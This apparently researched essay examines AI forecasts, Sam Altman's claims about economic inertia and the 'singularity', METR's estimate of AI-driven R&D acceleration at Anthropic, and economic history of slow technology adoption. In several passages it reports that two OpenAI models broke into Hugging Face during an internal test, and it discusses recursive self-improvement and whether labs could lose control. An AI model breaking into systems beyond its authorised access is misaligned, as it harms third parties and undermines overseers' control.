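AI 2027 was also too fast, but only slightly. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the AI Futures Project estimated that events were moving at 70% to 90% of the scenario's speed. At 75%, an event the scenario placed one year after its start would take 16 months to arrive. The group had overestimated how much AI was speeding up programmers, and a predicted national push by China had not happened. The group said its biggest error was about public attention to AI, which had barely changed on the survey it chose. But the scenario's revenue forecast was much too low. On these measures, the most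 aggressive forecasters were closer to being too optimistic about the technology and too pessimistic about customers, which is the opposite of what we would expect if Altman's account held everywhere.

A much older case came up in the Senra interview. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, and Alan Turing were said to have expected thinking machines within about 15 years. The claim rests on a 1977 interview in which Shannon recalled that the two of them, who had met at Bell Labs during the war, thought a computer equal to the human brain should be possible in ten or fifteen years. Turing was more careful in print. In 1950 he predicted that it would take about fifty years for a machine to be able to fool an average questioner 30% of the time in a five-minute conversation. The case is a good example of experts being too ambitious about what machines could do, but it has nothing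 to do with customers' habits.

In this evidence, only company leaders were too ambitious as a group, and their clearest misses were about how soon AI would change work. AI 2027 was somewhat too ambitious about capability, and Hinton was far too ambitious about one profession. The experts, superforecasters and members of the public in the surveys were not too ambitious as groups.

### Where forecasters stood in late 2026

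Most of those who changed their minds in 2026 came to expect faster progress. Between mid-2025 and spring 2026, the most common answer among LEAP's superforecasters about AI's importance by 2040 rose from "technology of the decade" to "technology of the century". They had been the most sceptical forecasters in Todd's scoring, but by spring they expected AGI slightly sooner than the experts did, with a median of 2047 against 2050. LEAP sets a high bar for AGI, which must outperform nine in ten professionals in every desk occupation at no more than five times the cost of a human. The panel also answered before the summer's results in mathematics.

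Those results led the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel to shorten his forecast. Early in 2026 he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, now expects AI as good as the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and as good as the best experts in every field by 2030. AI is strongest at problems with a checkable answer, and the philosopher Toby Ord has pointed out that there is very little evidence it can ask powerful questions or open new fields of mathematics. Patel replies that AI companies don't need it to, because they want changes to training methods that measurably improve a model, and they can test those changes by running them.

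In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) said it was "totally wrong" to think that a system like GPT-6 could automate all white-collar jobs, because current models lack basic abilities to learn. He therefore agrees with Altman that adoption lags but, unlike Altman, he blames the models rather than the customers.

Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, expects full automation later, with a median forecast of 2040. In Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Erdil put the chance of AI more competent than any human expert before 2029 at about 20%, while Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project put it above 50%. They disagree about whether better AI can keep speeding up AI research when the supply of chips and real-world data stays roughly fixed. Kokotajlo thinks it probably can, but Erdil thinks the evidence for such a long feedback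 loop is too weak. Erdil still expects AI that can beat any video game on the online store Steam by the end of 2027, and robots that fold laundry at about human speed.

### Is this "AI as normal technology"?

Altman's August remark sounds much like an argument the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made 16 months earlier. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compared AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society over decades as people learned to use them. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) stressed that "normal" does not mean mundane or predictable, and that people won over by GPT-5's disappointing launch may have misunderstood the thesis. The thesis is mainly about how fast people and organisations change, so the quality of any one model neither confirms nor refutes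 it.

Altman now agrees with them on that. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) restated the position in November in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They expect AI to keep improving quickly, but its effects to arrive only as fast as people and organisations change. They also value existing institutions as a source of stability, much as Altman is grateful for inertia.

Altman and Kapoor's group disagree about the technology itself. The 2025 essay rejects the idea that AI is a potentially superintelligent entity, almost a separate species, while Altman runs a company that is trying to build superintelligence. Kapoor and his co-authors also see a growing gap between what AI does on tasks with checkable answers and what it does on open-ended ones. When they had leading agents write research papers, expert reviewers rejected the papers. The result is evidence against Patel's forecast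 as much as Altman's, but the test covered agents from mid-2026, and the group plans to repeat it with better ones.

They also explain the delay differently. Altman talks about people who keep their old tools. Kapoor and colleagues mention organisational inertia too, but also regulation, professional norms and political opposition. If AI finds a promising drug, patients still wait years for clinical trials, however eager their doctors are, and a better app would not shorten that wait. The three researchers want to ask which parts of the testing could safely go faster, which means changing the institutions that approve drugs. Altman's remedy is a better product, which OpenAI could build and sell.

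## How can AI be "in the singularity" and still change the economy slowly?

Four weeks before the Senra interview came out, Altman said on another podcast that "we are now, like, in the singularity". That is compatible with an economy that has "so much inertia", for two reasons. First, the word usually means the point at which AI improves itself so fast that nobody can predict what follows, but Altman uses it for something much milder. Second, research inside an AI company can speed up a great deal while most of the economy goes on as before. The second reason holds only as long as AI still needs people to reorganise their work around it.

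### The July claim

Ti Morse's podcast, *Relentless*, released the episode with Altman on 25 July 2026. In the Fortune article *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) quoted him as adding "This is the moment" and saying that for the first time in more than a decade he had thought about "what is the next thing". Days earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that two of its models had broken into another AI company, Hugging Face, during an internal test, and much of the argument about Altman's claim concerned that breach.

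Zahn (2026), in *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived*, reported for ABC News that Altman meant AI could now improve itself. ABC quotes Altman saying that he and his colleagues are now in the moment they used to discuss at lunch "in a very not-serious way", and that it will be "awesome for the world", but it does not quote him saying that AI can improve itself.

In translation, 凤凰网 reports Altman as saying that everything is growing exponentially and that no single moment looks like the tipping point, although the curve could still go one way or another. That is an odd thing to say alongside "This is the moment". The Chinese article seems to mix in lines from one of his essays, so it is an unreliable source for his exact words, but he has expressed the thought before.

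Altman's August remark was less of a retreat than it looks, because he had already allowed for slow absorption of AI in July. The VC Corner's newsletter *Sam Altman Says We're Already Living Inside the Singularity* paraphrased him as expecting most jobs to adapt better than people fear. He named mathematics as the exception, because AI's abilities had arrived faster than the field could absorb them.

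Elon Musk had made the same claim on X a few days before Altman, and in May Google DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis, had spoken of the "foothills of the singularity", as The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?* reports. Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, called such talk "made up".

### What the word used to mean

The idea goes back to the British statistician I. J. Good, who in 1965 imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that was far better than any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion".

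Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, described the singularity in a 1993 essay. *Sam Altman says we're 'in the singularity' with AI* (Riemer and Peter, 2026) gives his definition as the point at which machine intelligence exceeds human intelligence and begins to improve itself so rapidly that people can no longer predict or control what happens. Ray Kurzweil's 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near* popularized the idea and predicted human-level AI around 2029 and a merging of people and computers around 2045.

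The loop alone does not guarantee an explosion. As Harris explains in a summary of the philosophical debate, each round of improvement leaves the system better equipped for the next. But the next round may also be harder. Suppose the first round takes a year. If each later round takes half as long as the one before, an unlimited number fit into two years. If each takes twice as long, the system completes only three in ten years. Thorstad (2024) argues in *Against the singularity hypothesis* that defenders of the hypothesis have not given enough support for the growth they assume.

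Altman describes a gradual singularity. In *The Gentle Singularity*, the June 2025 essay that also contains his predictions for specific years, he had already written that "we are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started". (An event horizon is the boundary around a black hole from which nothing can return.) He described researchers using AI to do AI research faster and called this a "larval version of recursive self-improvement", which he distinguished from a system that rewrites its own code without help. He wrote that an exponential curve always looks vertical when you look ahead and flat when you look back, and he expected each advance to seem astonishing for a while and then become routine.

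On this account, daily life is supposed to feel normal, so slow economic change doesn't count against it. But the account is also very hard to refute. Quiroz-Gutierrez points out that anyone who holds it can treat each new ability as another sign that the transformation has arrived. It is also unclear what Altman thought had changed by July 2026 if the takeoff had started by June 2025.

The classical idea is easier to check because it implies two tests. AI must be improving itself without human direction, and the future must have become impossible to predict. Vinge was looser about the first test, since he also counted people who became superhumanly intelligent by working closely with computers, which is closer to what AI companies do now.

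### The critics' objections

Riemer and Peter, professors at the University of Sydney, argue that today's models cannot make themselves smarter. A model's weights, the numbers set during training, stay fixed while it runs, so the model that broke into Hugging Face learned nothing from the break-in. Building a smarter model requires another training run, with data that people select and tens of thousands of specialised chips.

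All this is true, but Good's machine only had to design a better successor, not alter itself. A model with fixed weights can help do that by writing code, running experiments and generating training data for the next model. Riemer and Peter accept that models do some of this work. Their remaining objection, that people still start and steer each round of development, is the right thing to check.

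They also object to the word "surpass". They write that there is "no single ladder" that humans and machines are both climbing, since AI far exceeds people at some tasks and is hopeless at others that any child can do. This is a fair objection to loose talk about AI overtaking humanity, but it matters less to the loop, which only needs AI to get better at AI research. A system that can't fold a shirt could still double how fast a laboratory improves its models.

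Brian Jackson, of the consultancy Info-Tech Research Group, told Fortune that a singularity would also require AI to set its own goals and sustain itself. At Hugging Face, the models were pursuing a task people had given them, and OpenAI could shut them down. That is good evidence that OpenAI had not permanently lost control, but Good's argument doesn't need an AI with its own goals. It applies even if a company tells an AI to build a better one, as long as the AI does the whole job.

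Gary Marcus complained that none of the executives had defined "singularity", which was true of Altman's July remarks, at least as the press quoted them. The philosopher Nick Bostrom was more sympathetic and saw the "first stirrings" of self-improvement. But he said that using current AI is like working with a brilliant recruit for whom it is "always their first day at the job", because the system does not keep learning. That weakness also affects ordinary firms, which have to explain their business to the AI repeatedly.

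### How much faster is AI research?

When Altman spoke in July, outsiders had little evidence about how much AI was speeding up AI research. In April, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures of capability. It attributed the change to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. People developed that method, so faster progress doesn't by itself show that AI is doing the research.

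Better evidence, about Anthropic rather than OpenAI, came on 5 November in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic for eleven weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staffing and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic let it use its models for free.

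METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main measure is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, that score has risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other methods of analysis gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

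When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. METR said it would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3. Anthropic's models also score close to the maximum on more and more of its benchmarks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that publicly available models are getting harder to measure too.

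METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for most of the current speed-up, perhaps 80%. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that other factors probably played a larger part in late 2025.

Readers can't check the central finding. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and METR says the company removed more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to avoid helping other developers. The removed material includes estimates of algorithmic progress, forecasts, and details of possible bottlenecks. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year, but the public can't verify that.

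There are some reasons to trust METR here. It could disclose which kinds of evidence Anthropic had removed, and it did. It also seems to have reached a conclusion that it did not expect: Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, says that METR's team had not anticipated a substantial acceleration. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement.)

Anthropic's private estimate was close to METR's. The company's public report in August described a significant speed-up from AI that had not yet reached a doubling. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), a private version put the figure just below two and called a higher one plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private version's indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks were low from the company's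 models as of 15 July, ten days before Altman's podcast appeared. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

Even so, AI had not passed the first test by November. Bot Mutiny reports METR's finding that AI could not yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of model training, although researchers described "signs of life". In August, OpenAI's agents still often needed people to step in on the longer tasks. The evidence fits Altman's "larval" loop well, but not an AI that improves itself without people.

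The future can still be predicted, though many people have done it badly. According to Mowshowitz, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. But forecasters who extended the fast trends did fairly well. A forecast that is off by some months is still useful, and the AI 2027 scenario has been off in both directions. Events up to mid-2026 had run somewhat behind it, while Mowshowitz puts METR's result several months ahead of it.

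### From the laboratory to the economy

Much of the speed-up is lost before anything leaves the laboratory. Anthropic has reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024, but that its models were improving only about twice as fast. Cotra (2026) explains the arithmetic connecting such numbers in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted evidence.

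A model's capability depends on training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the methods that use it. When two quantities multiply, their growth rates add. If methods improve at rate $a$ and compute grows at rate $c$, capability grows at $a+c$. To double that with no change in compute growth, methods must improve at a rate of $2a+c$. Compared with the old rate, that is

$$\frac{2a+c}{a}=2+\frac{c}{a}$$

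times as fast. If methods and compute used to contribute equally, methods must now improve three times as fast. If methods contributed two-thirds of the growth, the answer is two and a half times. Cotra's estimate is 2.5 to 3, which she widens to 2 to 3 because the size of the speed-up is uncertain.

Better methods require both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and computing power is fixed, results grow with the square root of labour, so a twofold to threefold gain takes four to nine times as much labour. Researchers also use up the easy ideas sooner at the faster pace, so Cotra guesses that the multiple of labour is now about ten, which on these assumptions only doubles progress. She compares this to a bubble in which each researcher lives through ten days for every day outside. Anthropic's staff informally put the multiple at about twelve.

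Cotra is much more worried about this than Altman. She writes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. But in her model, extra labour achieves less and less if the computing power for experiments does not keep up, which could prevent that outcome. Anthropic redacted the details that would help settle the matter.

The gain shrinks further outside the laboratory. METR measured scores on well-specified tasks and calls the link to broader real-world ability uncertain. A manager's request, unlike a benchmark problem, often depends on information it doesn't include, such as an earlier conversation. Customers also get weaker models. The forecaster Peter Wildeford, whom Mowshowitz quotes, points out that the acceleration appears only when the data include companies' unreleased models, and that the companies run their AI with far more computing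 power than customers do.

Then people and firms have to change what they do. Suppose a new ability would have taken four years to arrive and firms would have needed eight more to reorganise around it. Doubling the pace of research cuts the four years to two, but the total wait falls only from twelve years to ten. The best argument for Altman's position is that a dramatic speed-up in research can bring economic change forward only modestly.

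### Would better AI shorten the wait?

The eight years in that example depend on how much people have to change. An AI bookkeeping assistant requires a bookkeeper to learn to check it, a manager to redesign the job, and software to connect it to the accounts. A system that takes a folder of receipts and returns finished books, as an outside accountant does, requires much less change, because the client has no new tool to learn and only has to switch accountants.

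OpenAI's researchers went from modest to heavy use of coding agents in less than eight months of 2026, a small example of how quickly habits can change once the product is good enough. However, they were unusually willing to use the agents, and their employer was paying.

Other firms may hesitate even when the AI can do the whole job. Pethokoukis (2026), in *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it*, argued in May that a new record for working autonomously would not by itself persuade American companies to hand over control. A firm that lets an AI prepare its tax return is still responsible to the tax office for any mistakes. It may want to see the system get a few years of returns right first, and a more capable model wouldn't shorten that wait.

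This reconciliation works for the AI of August 2026, which still needed people to brief it, supervise it and fit it into their work, but it gets weaker as AI needs less of this help. Altman told Senra that the smartest models were about to overtake the smartest people. If he is right, and the models also learn to finish whole jobs reliably, the slow transition he is grateful for could be much shorter than his examples of customers' habits suggest. He did not mention this possibility in the published quotations about timelines.

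### Safety as another source of delay

Within two weeks of the Senra interview, Altman was talking about a delay that had nothing to do with customers. At a G20 innovation summit in North Carolina in early September, he said that the next generation of models would be "sobering for everybody", according to Axios' *Sam Altman's sobering siren*. He promised "much, much, much more capable models" soon. But he also suspected that from then on progress in alignment and safety would set the pace for companies like his. (Alignment is the work of making AI do what people intend.)

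OpenAI slowed Astra for the extra cybersecurity tests and also paused training runs to strengthen its safeguards, as Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026) reports. The training pause OpenAI announced in August lasted two weeks. OpenAI launched Astra on 3 September, about six weeks after disclosing the Hugging Face breach, so the extra testing after the breach probably delayed the launch by weeks at most.

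Industry leaders still spoke highly of Astra despite its slowed release. Altman told customers at a preview that he expected it to be the first model to invent new things "in a way that matters". OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman greeted the launch with "Welcome to the AGI era". Huang also called Astra AGI, although he had dismissed talk of the singularity.

In the Fortune interview, Altman said that OpenAI should not train or release a model unless it can make a credible case that people can control and monitor the model. Delaying a release slows adoption, while pausing a training run delays the capability itself. In August he had attributed slow change to the habits of people outside the laboratory. By September he expected some of the delay to come from inside it, which was a reason for longer capability timelines that he had not given Senra in the passage about timelines.

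## Why do people and companies keep their old tools when better ones exist?

People keep old tools partly out of habit, but often because switching is expensive or the new tool is worse at something they care about. Altman didn't separate these reasons when he said that changing behaviour is "much harder than the tech nerds realize". They affect timelines differently, because a better or cheaper product can quickly remove a practical obstacle, while a habit may outlast several good products.

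### Altman's inbox

Altman offered himself as an example. According to The AI Corner, he told Senra that he had "for 20 years been using computers the same way", and that nothing else about him felt so inconsistent. He pastes text between messaging apps, works through to-do lists and scrolls down his inbox looking for the least painful message to open. Codex could do much of this faster. The Next Web reports his explanation that part of his mind still regards such chores as "what it means to work".

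He added that he would sincerely deny enjoying this routine if anyone asked, "but by revealed preference, I have a better way to do it now". Revealed preference is the economists' idea that what people do is better evidence of what they want than what they say. Applied strictly, it implies that Altman prefers his old way of working, all things considered, which makes it odd to call Codex the better way. In 新浪网's translation he partly accepts this, saying that his behaviour makes no sense unless he secretly likes the old way or gets some satisfaction from it.

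Altman may also be avoiding work and risk that a comparison of speed leaves out. He has to tell the agent what he wants and check what it wrote, and he takes the blame if it sends an investor the wrong answer. In October 2025 he described a more ambitious replacement for email and office software to the economist Tyler Cowen on Conversations with Tyler (*Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence*). His agent and the other person's agent would settle most things and involve the two humans only when necessary. Cowen asked how far OpenAI was from having this for its own staff, and Altman answered "very far".

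Codex improved a lot in the ten months between the two interviews. But the usefulness of a system like that also depends on whether other people use one. If the people Altman emails still write their own replies, his agent has no other agent to settle things with. Economists call this a network effect, meaning that a product becomes more valuable as more people use it. Early users therefore benefit the least, even when the product is good.

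### Habit and the status quo

Psychologists define a habit as a response that a familiar setting triggers without a new decision. In *The Pull of the Past* (2011), Neal, Wood and colleagues gave cinema-goers either fresh or week-old popcorn. People who usually ate popcorn at the cinema ate about as much of it stale as fresh, even though they disliked the stale popcorn. In a meeting room, people with the same habit ate less of the stale popcorn. Opening his inbox may trigger Altman's old routine in the same way that the cinema triggered theirs.

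Ingrained habits can change while the old choice is still available, so The AI Corner's conclusion that they change only when it disappears entirely is too strong. OpenAI's researchers moved from modest to heavy use of coding agents within months in 2026, though they could still write code by hand.

People also favour what they already have when they stop to think about it. William Samuelson and Richard Zeckhauser named this status quo bias in *Status Quo Bias in Decision Making* (1988). They gave almost 500 students questionnaires about imaginary decisions. In one, the student inherits a large sum from a great-uncle and chooses among shares in a moderately risky company, shares in a very risky one, Treasury bills and municipal bonds. Some students read only that they had inherited money to invest. Others read that a significant part of it was already in one of the four investments, and that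 the taxes and fees for changing would be insignificant. Students chose an investment more often when the great-uncle had already chosen it.

Samuelson and Zeckhauser found the same pattern in the pension choices of American academics. The median participant had never changed how the scheme divided their money between investments.

A survey of electricity customers in California gives a better idea of how large the effect may be. Hartman, Doane and Woo (1991), in *Consumer Rationality and the Status Quo*, asked two groups to rank combinations of price and reliability. One group had a reliable supply and the other had frequent power cuts. About 60% of the first group ranked their existing service first, and only 6% preferred the other group's service with a 30% discount. In the second group, 58% ranked their own unreliable service first, and 6% wanted the reliable supply for 30% more. Some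 of those with frequent cuts may have bought generators or got used to candles, so bias may not explain the whole result. But practical differences are unlikely to explain why both groups so strongly preferred the service they already had.

A likely cause is loss aversion, the tendency to feel a loss more strongly than a gain of the same size. Suppose an email agent saves Altman 20 minutes a day, and the control he gives up is worth 12 minutes to him. He should switch, because he would gain eight minutes overall. But if he counts losses double, the lost control feels like 24 minutes, which is more than the 20 he saves, so he keeps his old tool.

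John Gourville, a marketing professor at Harvard, applied this to new products in *Eager Sellers and Stony Buyers* (2006). He argued that customers overvalue what they have by a factor of about three, and that developers overvalue their new product by about the same factor because they already see it as the normal way to do things. The resulting ninefold mismatch is a rule of thumb, not a measurement. Gourville's argument is close to what Altman meant about tech nerds, and it explains why people who build AI would keep predicting dates that are too early.

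### When waiting makes sense

Someone with no attachment to the old tool still has to learn the new one. Suppose it saves 20 minutes every working day and takes 30 hours to master. Thirty hours is 1,800 minutes, so the time spent learning pays for itself after

$$\frac{1800}{20}=90$$

working days, or 18 weeks. Anyone who expects to use the tool for years should learn it.

Now suppose that a better tool will replace it in six months, or about 130 working days. A user who could master the first tool immediately would save 43 hours before then, 13 more than the learning took. But few people can set aside most of a working week for this. At half an hour a day, learning takes 60 working days, which leaves 70 days of savings. Those add up to about 23 hours, nearly seven fewer than the learning took. It is better to wait, unless at least seven hours of the learning will still be useful with the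 next tool.

Fast progress in AI can therefore delay adoption, at least for a while. Anyone who ignored the weak agents of 2025 and began with the stronger ones of 2026 probably lost little. But if a better tool is always six months away, a user who keeps waiting never saves any time. Waiting makes less sense when tools are easy to learn. If mastering one takes five hours instead of 30, the user recovers that time in 15 working days, and the next release hardly matters.

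A manager who sees an employee using the old program can't tell whether the employee does so out of habit or has worked out that switching isn't worth the time it takes to learn the new one. One way to find out would be to pay employees for the time they spend learning it. If they then switched, the cost of learning was the obstacle.

### What holds a firm back

Firms face these costs for every employee. They also face delays that individuals don't, such as those caused by the data access, compliance and budget problems in SiliconANGLE's paraphrase of Altman.

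The simplest reason is an existing contract. Suppose a firm pays $50,000 a year for accounting software, with 18 months left on the contract, and a new AI product costs $30,000 a year. The firm owes the remaining $75,000 whether it switches or not, so switching today adds $45,000 to its costs over those 18 months. Unless the new product saves work worth at least that much, the finance director should wait, even if everyone in the accounts department hates the old software.

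An agent also needs access to the firm's information. To handle customer complaints, it has to see orders, payments and deliveries, which many firms keep in separate systems with separate permissions. Someone has to connect the systems and decide what the agent may read or change. Wider access makes the agent more useful but also makes a mistake or a break-in more damaging. After the Hugging Face breach, security managers had good reason to be careful about granting it.

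Compliance can also delay the switch to new tools. American lenders have to give rejected applicants specific reasons, so a bank can't let an agent refuse loans until it can document how the agent decides, and using a faster agent doesn't shorten that work much.

Budgets cause delay because firms usually set them once a year. A firm that set its budget in November may have no money for a product that appears in February until the following January. Agents are also hard to budget for when the supplier charges by use. A firm with 100 employees who each used $600 worth of computing a day, roughly what the median OpenAI researcher used in August 2026, would owe about $15 million over 250 working days. Most office workers would need far less, but a finance department can't know how much less until the workers have tried the agents.

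Existing suppliers also improve their products. If the accounting vendor adds an AI assistant to its program, the firm gets some of the benefit without switching, and the newcomer has to beat the improved version. Lütke was trying to do this for Shopify when he rebuilt it at night. Such improvements also weaken Altman's evidence for inertia, because people who "keep buying from the same company" may be using AI heavily inside that company's product, and their work may have changed a lot.

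### Electric motors in old factories

The economic historian Paul David made the best-known historical argument that new technology is adopted slowly. In *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), he asked why computers had done so little for productivity by the late 1980s and compared them with electricity. The first central power stations opened in the early 1880s, but in 1899 electric motors still provided less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories. They took roughly another two decades to reach half.

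A factory of the 1880s had one large steam engine or water wheel, which turned long shafts that ran through the building. Belts connected each machine to a shaft. This arrangement favoured compact buildings of several floors, with the machines that needed the most power closest to the source. At first, many owners who bought electric motors used them to turn the existing shafts and belts. They saved some fuel, but the work stayed much the same.

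The larger gains came when each machine had its own motor. Owners could then put up lighter, single-storey buildings, arrange the machines in the order of the work, and stop one machine for repairs without stopping a whole row. But this often meant abandoning a building that still worked. According to David, the change spread slowly before the 1920s largely because replacing serviceable factories did not pay. In the 1920s, growth in motor capacity statistically accounted for about half of the acceleration in manufacturing productivity.

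This history supports Altman's timeline better than it supports his explanation. The delay lasted about 40 years, but David's factory owners kept steam because they were waiting for old buildings to wear out and for electricity to become cheap, not out of habit. Expanding industries electrified sooner because they were building new factories anyway. That fits Altman's expectation of a boom in small businesses, since a new firm has no old factory to write off.

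The comparison has limits, and David himself warned against taking it literally. Companies can copy software at almost no cost and install it without construction work. AI could also help redesign the work, which an electric motor could not. But a company's procedures and job descriptions can last as long as a building, and accountants do not write them off after 20 years.

### Costs that come before the gains

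Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson turned this idea into a theory of measurement in *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021). To benefit from a technology like electricity or AI, firms first have to train people, reorganise work and develop new processes. Official statistics largely fail to count these investments as output because most of them are intangible. Measured productivity is therefore too low while firms are investing and too high later, when they collect the returns. On a graph, it dips and then rises, like the letter J.

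Suppose a firm of 100 people normally sells $10 million of services a year. It assigns ten of them to clean up its data and redesign its work around an agent, and sales fall to $9 million. Measured output per worker drops by 10%. If the redesign is worth $1 million, the firm has produced as much as before, but part of its output is a better way of working that it hasn't sold. Two years later all 100 are back at their usual work and sales reach $11 million. Measured productivity then jumps, although part of the gain is a return on the earlier investment.

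After adjusting for intangible investment connected with computers and software, the three economists estimated that American productivity at the end of 2017 was 15.9% above the official level. They inferred the size of this investment partly from firms' stock market values, so the estimate would be too high if investors had been too optimistic.

Because of the J-curve, weak productivity figures don't prove that AI is useless or that nobody is changing how they work. But the J-curve can also be used to excuse a bad investment, because in the first year a firm that has wasted $1 million on a bad system has the same figures as the firm in the example. Altman may have been right about the dip when he asked in May 2026 for more time before judging AI's effect on productivity, but only a later rise would show that he was.

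### The S-shaped curve and its limits

Economists often describe the spread of a technology with a logistic curve, which is shaped like a stretched S. Its formula is

$$S(t)=\frac{K}{1+e^{-r(t-t_0)}}$$

where $S(t)$ is the share of people or firms using the technology at time $t$, $K$ is the share that will eventually use it, $r$ sets the speed, and $t_0$ is the moment when half of the eventual users have adopted it. The curve follows from a simple assumption, that adoption is fastest when there are many users to learn from and many people left to persuade. At the start there are few users to copy, and at the end almost nobody is left.

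Zvi Griliches's *Hybrid Corn* (1957) fitted such curves to the spread of a new kind of maize among American farmers. The maize spread faster and further where it was more profitable. Farmers in slower regions had less to gain from switching, so they were not necessarily more stubborn.

The curve describes the past much better than it predicts the future, because early figures contain little information about the ceiling. The table compares two imaginary technologies. Both start with 1.4% of firms and have $r=0.5$ a year, but the first eventually reaches 80% of firms and the second only 20%.

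| Year | Ceiling of 80% | Ceiling of 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.4% | 1.4% |
| 2 | 3.8% | 3.5% |
| 4 | 9.5% | 7.3% |
| 8 | 40% | 16% |
| 16 | 79% | 20% |

After two years, researchers could not tell them apart with an ordinary survey, but after eight, one has changed the economy while the other has found a niche. Forecasters also can't use the formula to work out whether habit, price or a missing feature is slowing the spread, or when something better will replace the technology. The formula also leaves out how much each user does with the technology, which is a serious gap for a tool that some people open once a week and others use all day.

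Netflix's early figures show how hard it is to predict how many households will eventually adopt a new service. In early 2003 its chief executive, Reed Hastings, aimed to reach 5% of households with a television nationally, according to Statementdog's *Netflix Inc (NFLX) 2002 Q4 法說會逐字稿*, a transcript of a call with investors. The company was then at 0.74%. Netflix (2005) reported that by the end of 2004 it had reached 9% of households in the San Francisco Bay Area and was still growing there.

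### What kept people going to Blockbuster

The Blockbuster in Altman's example was a shop he used to drive past on his way to school. He is right that people kept going to such shops long after Netflix appeared. Netflix began in April 1998, and Blockbuster peaked more than six years later, with about 9,100 shops in the United States and 24 other countries, according to Blockbuster's *Form 10-K* (2005). It still had about 8,000 in September 2008, according to the Los Angeles Times (2008). It filed for bankruptcy in 2010.

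But for much of that time, Netflix was not a better choice for most households. At first it charged for each film, plus postage and late fees, and its unlimited subscription started only in September 1999. It never carried video cassettes. At the end of 2002, 34% of American households with a television had a stand-alone DVD player, according to Netflix's *Annual Report on Form 10-K* (2003). Some others could play discs on a computer or games console. Blockbuster's figures show that the share of households with DVD passed half only during 2003, the year Altman turned 18. For most of his school years, a majority of families probably couldn't have watched a Netflix disc on their television.

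Netflix customers also had to wait for the post. At the end of 2002, it could generally deliver the next day to just over half of its subscribers, so a family that decided at six on a Friday to watch a film that evening needed a shop. James Keyes, Blockbuster's chief executive, said in OC Weekly's *For a Former Video Store Giant, Not Such a Blockbuster Decade* that the store offered "immediate gratification". Ted Sarandos of Netflix, who had once managed a video shop, says in Semafor's *‘We have to do this really well, all the time’* that almost nobody who came in on a Friday night got the film they wanted, and that customers hated late fees most of all. Both men had a company to defend, but both can be right, since a customer who misses the new release may still take something else home.

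Netflix's figures suggest that delivery speed mattered. When it opened local shipping centres to provide overnight delivery, its share of households rose in a single quarter from 1.7% to 2.2% in Sacramento and from 1.3% to 1.7% in Boston. Both increases were about 30%, while the company's revenue grew by 11% that quarter. The Bay Area, where Netflix's *Annual Report on Form 10-K* for 2003 says most deliveries had taken one day since the launch, was far ahead of the rest of the country. Other factors may also explain these differences, because Netflix chose places where it expected many customers, and the Bay Area was richer and keener on technology than most regions.

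Price also kept some people away. By the end of 2004 a Netflix subscription cost $17.99 a month. If a shop charged $4 a film, Netflix was cheaper only for households that rented at least five films a month. Those households also got a much wider choice, with more than 30,000 titles. Someone who rented twice a month paid less at the shop, provided they returned the films on time.

Habit may also have played a part. By then, Netflix could reach more than 85% of its subscribers in about one business day, and 65% of households with a television had a DVD player. Yet outside the Bay Area only 2.3% of households subscribed. Price and the wait can't easily account for all of that gap, and some people must have driven to the shop because they always had. Others may not have heard of Netflix, and the figures don't distinguish between the two groups.

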